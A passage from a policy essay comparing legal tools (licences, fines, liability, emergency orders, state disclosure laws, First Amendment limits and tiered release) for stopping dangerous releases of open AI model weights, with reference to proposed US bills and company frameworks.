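| Liability | An injured person sues | The injured person, that the release caused the harm | The developer may publish | Ordinary negligence law |

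The choice of form matters more for published weights than for hosted models, because an authority that acts late can still have a hosted model switched off but usually can't undo the release of weights. A licence is the only form in the table that keeps weights private until the authority approves their release. It also holds back harmless models, and an understaffed office could stop every open release without finding fault with any of them.

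A ban that follows a failed test is as strong as a licence only if the law requires the test before release. A court order can prevent a release only if the agency hears about it early enough. Suppose the agency needs 20 days to prepare its case and a judge needs 5 days to rule. If the developer gives 10 days' notice, the weights will have been public for 15 days when the judge issues the order. A duty to notify has the same weakness unless the developer also has to wait before releasing the weights.

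Liability can't stop a release, although the prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful. A victim would have to prove that the attackers used the developer's model, that it made a real difference, and that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. Many developers also couldn't pay. A company worth $100 million could cover at most a tenth of the $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as a catastrophe.

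### Fines and later restrictions

A daily fine works well against a developer that can end the violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, anyone who violates an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation. A developer that kept a hosted model running for 30 days in defiance of an order could owe $300 million, so it would have a strong reason to switch the model off on the first day.

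If the developer publishes the weights instead, the fine depends on whether the violation is the single act of publishing or continues for as long as copies circulate, which the bill doesn't settle. For a single act, the maximum fine is $10 million, which a rich company might be willing to pay. If the violation continues, the fine could reach $3.65 billion in a year, and the developer couldn't stop it from growing. The bill's criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation suits published weights better, because it gives individual executives a reason to hesitate before the upload.

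Another problem with fines tied to revenue is that they can be small even for a laboratory with a large budget. Anthropic's framework would scale civil penalties for missed evaluations and reports with a company's global annual revenue. With a penalty of 2%, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $10 million. A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on research but earned only $50 million, because it gave its models away, would pay $1 million for the same violation.

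Restrictions on use have little effect once a model's weights are published, for the same reasons that recall is difficult. Under Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down its system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This power would be strong against a hosted model, but if the weights were public, the company could comply fully by stopping its own servers while others kept running the model.

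The Kill Switch Act also has a gap for hosted models. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's remedies and their timing

Of the remedies in Anthropic's framework, a ban on deploying further models fits open-weight developers best. The developer still controls its next model, so the threat of a ban could influence how it handles the current one. However, the ban would last until the developer corrected the violation. A company that hosts a model can correct it by adding safeguards, but a company that has released a dangerous model's weights can't recall them. Lawmakers would have to define what counts as a correction, perhaps a better testing process, or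 the ban could become permanent.

The framework offers several safeguards against overreach, which lawmakers could combine:

- The agency could act only on the violations listed in the law, and not on its own view of the risk.
- It would have to treat models of equivalent capability consistently, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure.
- It might have to sue for any remedy. In an emergency it could impose a provisional one, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

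Limiting the agency to listed violations protects developers from an official who simply dislikes open models. It also prevents the agency from acting on classified intelligence about a planned attack if neither the developer's assessment nor the independent evaluation found a significant risk.

Timing is a more serious difficulty for published weights. Developers would publish a system card when they deployed a model and a risk report every six months. The independent evaluator would review the most recent risk report, but nothing in the text requires that review to come before a release. A developer could publish a model's weights in January, describe the risks in a June report, and receive the evaluator's criticism in July. The agency could then fine the company or stop its next model, but people would already have had six months to download this one.

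The framework would therefore deter dangerous weight releases more than prevent them. A developer that expected to fail might well hold back its weights, as critics of the proposal fear. But a careless developer, or one that disagreed with the evaluator, could release them before an independent test. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring such a test, on a modified copy, before any weight release, while letting hosted models launch with the system card alone.

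### OpenAI's review without a veto

In early June, a few days before Anthropic released its framework, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under the blueprint, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before release, which is the right time to test them. But Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI couldn't block a deployment, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

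A review without a veto still has some value. If CAISI found that a model could exploit common software, it could warn the companies responsible and give them time to prepare fixes. The finding would also make it harder for the developer to claim later that it hadn't known about the danger. OpenAI's blueprint relies on this second effect, because it would not give developers a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm. Khan sees liability as the part that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint reduces it to a single principle.

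With the deadline, whether CAISI finishes evaluating a model before its release depends on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI can finish 10 evaluations a year and developers submit 14, four models will reach the public before their evaluations are complete. If those four are hosted, CAISI can finish evaluating them after release and the developers can fix any problems found. CAISI could make the deadline less dangerous by evaluating models with planned weight releases first.

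Khan thinks a government evaluator might also be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI wants for other checks, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. This seems right for closed American models, but more developers than that publish capable weights, and their number would grow as training became cheaper.

Khan also objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its evaluation and liability rules depend on the term, and that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control. A vague definition matters more when the evaluator has a veto, because it could then decide whether a model ever reaches the public rather than just cause an argument. The case for giving CAISI a veto is therefore strongest for biological and cyber capabilities, where evaluators at least have working tests.

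### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
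2. To go further, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Commerce Department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the court may set the order aside only on limited grounds, such as finding it arbitrary or unlawful.

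Under one clause, an order may restrict deployment "through particular means or channels of access", or make it depend on specified safeguards. The Secretary could therefore forbid a developer to publish a model's weights without restricting its hosted service. This would be close to a coherent response when the danger comes from people removing safeguards.

The time limits are more awkward. Once an order has lapsed, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against much the same deployment unless the facts have materially changed, and can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If new evidence appears after a lapse, the Secretary can still have a hosted model switched off, but a developer can upload weights as soon as the order lapses, and any later order comes too late. To keep weights private for three years, the Secretary would have to issue a final order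 and renew it at least 11 times. Each renewal would give the developer a fair chance to show that defences had improved, but a distracted or sympathetic Secretary could also allow the release by failing to renew the order.

It is also unclear whether a danger that arises months after publication would count as imminent. Suppose a model could help someone make a pathogen, but the attacker would need a year to learn the laboratory work. An order could prevent the attack only if it came before the weights were published, when the attack would still be at least a year away. Since the bill includes "impending" risks, the Secretary could argue that publication, the irreversible step, is imminent even if the harm isn't, but a court might disagree. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that the Secretary should measure the urgency of a weight release from its planned publication date.

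The Secretary would also need to know that a release was coming. A developer has to publish its transparency report before "or concurrently with" deploying a model, so the report and the weights could appear at the same time. About every three months, large developers would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which might give some warning. If a licensed evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the very largest developers, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller developer of frontier models could publish a model before any official had heard of it.

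A law could combine the early look at models in OpenAI's blueprint with this bill's power to stop a release, since neither proposal has both. It could require a developer to submit a model 30 days before publishing its weights and allow an emergency order during that time. Most releases would go ahead after a month's delay.

The bill gives licensed evaluators considerable protection from lawsuits. If an evaluator approves a model that later contributes to a catastrophe, victims can sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without this protection, but it also leaves evaluators with less to fear from wrongly approving a model. The bill would still revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the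 problem and recommended a good enough fix.

### State laws and the end of the congressional session

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's co-author, groups the three with that bill's own rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. It doesn't require official approval before release, and neither of the other two appears to set up a licensing system. A company could accurately report that its model was dangerous, publish the weights and still comply with SB 53, so long as its own framework allowed the release.

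Disclosure laws such as SB 53 can still influence a release. A developer that must describe its tests publicly may be embarrassed to admit that it never tried removing the model's refusals, and it can face a penalty if it lies. But SB 53 gives state officials no power to stop a release, even after they read an alarming report.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, including any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. Only the federal government could then block a release for catastrophic risk, and normally only in an emergency.

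The federal duties would also leave a gap before they took full effect. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and the largest developers would have a further year after the first suitable evaluator received its licence. If officials used the full 180 days, those developers could operate for about 18 months without the required evaluator, even if licensing took no time. Khan warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would also displace state laws. Such a gap is worse for open weights than for hosted services, because a developer can't recall weights released during it.

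Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, made a related complaint about a three-year limit on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December event (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The limit appeared in a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which developed into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft already contained the main parts of the July bill, including incident reports and independent verification. The July bill sets no end date for the limit on state laws.

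The House of Representatives sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in early September. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that after the November elections Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might advance it without its other main author, the Republican Obernolte. Obernolte told reporters he still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

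Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would survive, but that Trahan had not released the full text. If that version passed, a state might be able to require tests before weight releases. Developers would then probably follow the rules of the strictest large state, because weights published online can be downloaded in every state.

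Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the session ends and is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. At the start of December, no comprehensive federal law had passed, so no statute written for AI safety allowed an American official to stop a weight release because a model had failed a test.

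### What the administration did in 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, 2026). Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, a developer can decline the review, or take part and ignore the result. The order is one of the lightest rules, lighter even than SB 53, which penalises developers for failing to report.

The export-control directive that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline later that month worked quickly because the company ran both models on its own servers. A similar directive against a model with published weights could not have stopped the copies at home or abroad. The government had in effect combined a voluntary test with a severe emergency power, and neither was designed for an irreversible release.

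The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of action. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to overturn an order that bypassed the procedure. But the limit applies only to orders based on that risk. An administration that gave a different reason for an export order, such as keeping technology from a rival state, might avoid the procedure's time limits and written findings. The bill would then protect developers most against the government's strongest safety argument.

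The voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy wants to end that exclusion, but there are practical arguments for keeping it. Once Moonshot publishes a model, CAISI can download and test it without an agreement. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese and might refuse to take part. The review also can't block a release, so including open-weight models wouldn't by itself keep a dangerous one off the internet.

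The first argument leaves out when the government learns about the danger. CAISI can test a closed model before or after launch, and the developer can act on the findings either way. For an open-weight model, the findings can change what the developer publishes only if they arrive before release. If CAISI had time to test only one kind of model before release, open-weight models would make more sense because nobody can recall them. The second argument doesn't apply to Meta, Google and OpenAI, which have all published weights.

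A developer that found the review burdensome could also avoid it by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away an expensive model for that reason alone, but a rule shouldn't reward the choice that is harder to reverse. Testing only closed models could be coherent if open-weight models were always much weaker, but they reach the same cyber capabilities four to seven months later.

Exempting open-weight models from a mandatory ban is easier to defend than exempting them from testing. An official might accept that a dangerous model should be tested, but conclude that blocking its release would achieve little because equivalent models were already public. That would be a reason to publish the test results and warn defenders, but not to skip the test.

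### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A licensing law for weights could violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the government's power to control speech. The argument is that publishing weights is a form of speech, that requiring permission before speech is a prior restraint (which American courts permit only in narrow circumstances), and that either the danger from a model or the procedure for assessing it doesn't meet the conditions for an exception.

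The main support for the first step comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence before posting it online. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three federal appeal judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, left some applications without a firm deadline, and barred courts from reviewing refusals.

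The decision is weaker support than people often assume. The court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing took place. The judges had also limited their reasoning to human-readable source code and did not rule on the machine-readable version of a program. A year later, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

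Weights resemble compiled code more than source code. Nobody writes them line by line, and a person reading billions of numbers can't tell what the developer meant. But researchers publish and study weights to share knowledge about how models work. A court might protect a university's release of a small research model for that reason and still doubt that a company uploading a commercial product is expressing an idea. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

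Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because it saw the order as aimed at what the program did rather than at any idea it expressed.

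The same reasoning fits a model that breaks into computers by itself better than one that explains how to grow a virus. The first performs a function, like the DVD program, while the second is closer to a book because it causes harm through information that a person reads and then uses. A rule against publishing the first kind would therefore probably be easier to defend, even though the second may be more dangerous.

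Courts are more suspicious of a law that requires people to get permission before they speak than of one that punishes them afterwards, because an official can suppress the speech without anyone else finding out what it was. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for film licensing. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court decides must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must decide promptly.

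In 2002, however, the Supreme Court held that a city didn't need all these safeguards when it required permits for large events in a park, because the permits didn't depend on what people planned to say. A government defending a licensing law would argue that its licences are like the park permits because they depend on a model's measured capability, regardless of any opinion the developer expresses or the model outputs. A developer would reply that evaluators measure capability by reading the model's answers, so the licence would still depend on content.

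If a court treated weights like films, a licence without deadlines or clear standards would be the most vulnerable to challenge. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, but it lets the Secretary impose an order without going to court. The developer then has to sue, and can raise only constitutional objections until there is a final order. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue, and its autumn draft, which requires a judge's order, come closer to the *Freedman* safeguards.

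The third step is to ask whether the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case months later after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a judge might stop a catastrophic release even if weights were fully protected speech, but that the justification could disappear once someone else published an equivalent model.

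Free-speech law usually puts the burden on the government and favours publication when officials are slow. A safety authority would prefer the opposite, because it could later reverse a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful publication. The *Freedman* rule allows a compromise, since it permits a short restraint while a court decides. A law could require 30 days' notice of a weight release, let the agency ask a judge for a temporary order within that time, and allow publication if the agency didn't ask or failed to prove its case.

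Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This makes practical sense, because if a court struck down the law after three years, every developer that had been refused a licence could publish immediately. Clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would make such a ruling less likely, and would also help a developer whose safe model had failed testing by mistake.

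### Releasing a model in tiers

An authority can permit some access to a model without allowing its weights to be published. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes a tiered approach, in which a developer releases a model as openly as its risk assessment and demonstrated safety justify. The table illustrates how a law might apply this idea, using tiers that don't come from the paper.

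| Result of testing | Widest access allowed | What could move the model up |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability, even after modification | Published weights | Already at the top |
| A dangerous capability that hosted safeguards contain | Hosted access for the public | Durable removal of the capability, or better defences |
| A dangerous capability that hosted safeguards don't contain | Hosted access for vetted users | Stronger safeguards |
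| Unsafe behaviour without a malicious user | Contained use by the developer and testers | A fix and a new test |

A mistaken refusal does less harm under a tiered rule. In the earlier invented example, hosted access brought 10 units of benefit and published weights 14. If an evaluator wrongly refuses publication, the public loses 4 units under a tiered rule that still allows hosted access, and 14 under a rule that bans the model entirely. An evaluator can therefore be stricter about weights, because mistaken refusals do less damage. A narrower restriction should also be easier to defend in court, and lawmakers can write one, as the FRONTIER Act's clause on channels of access shows.

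DeepSeek's voluntary policy of December 2026 already separates the top two tiers, but the company can change its mind when a competitor publishes a similar model.

Some hospitals and researchers would still need the weights themselves. A developer could give them copies under contract, but the risk of a leak grows with each copy. If each partner has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 partners and 39% with 50. An authority that allowed this arrangement would have to limit the number of partners or require them to run the model on secure machines that the developer could inspect.

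Somebody also has to decide who counts as a vetted user. A closed company might approve its own customers quickly and keep a rival's researchers waiting. Universities in poorer countries might find it hard to prove to a company in San Francisco that they are trustworthy. An independent body could do the vetting, but it would need money and staff, and its list of people with access to dangerous tools would interest spy agencies.

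Hosting also costs money, because a university that is only allowed to host a model has to buy or rent the computers to run it. If it published the weights, it could let other people pay for the computers. Cloud companies might host the model for it, but the university would then have to trust them with the weights, and each company would need to enforce the same safeguards.

Developers may also stop at the hosted tier mainly because it is profitable, while citing safety as the reason. A tiered rule can't force anyone to publish, but it could at least require the authority to announce when a model has qualified for publication, so that customers would know the remaining restriction was a business decision.

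If a foreign developer releases the weights of a model as dangerous as one that an American company may only host, keeping the American weights private prevents little further harm, and it would seem reasonable to allow their release. But if every authority relaxed its limit whenever someone else published, the least careful developer in the world would set the limit for all of them. An authority could allow the American release only when tests showed that it added no capability to what was already public, without relaxing the limit for future models.

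The last step, from hosted access to published weights, needs its own test, because a good record under hosted safeguards doesn't show that a copy without them is safe. Just before the release, evaluators would have to modify a copy and test it again with the best tools then available, because people may have found better ways to use the model since the first test.
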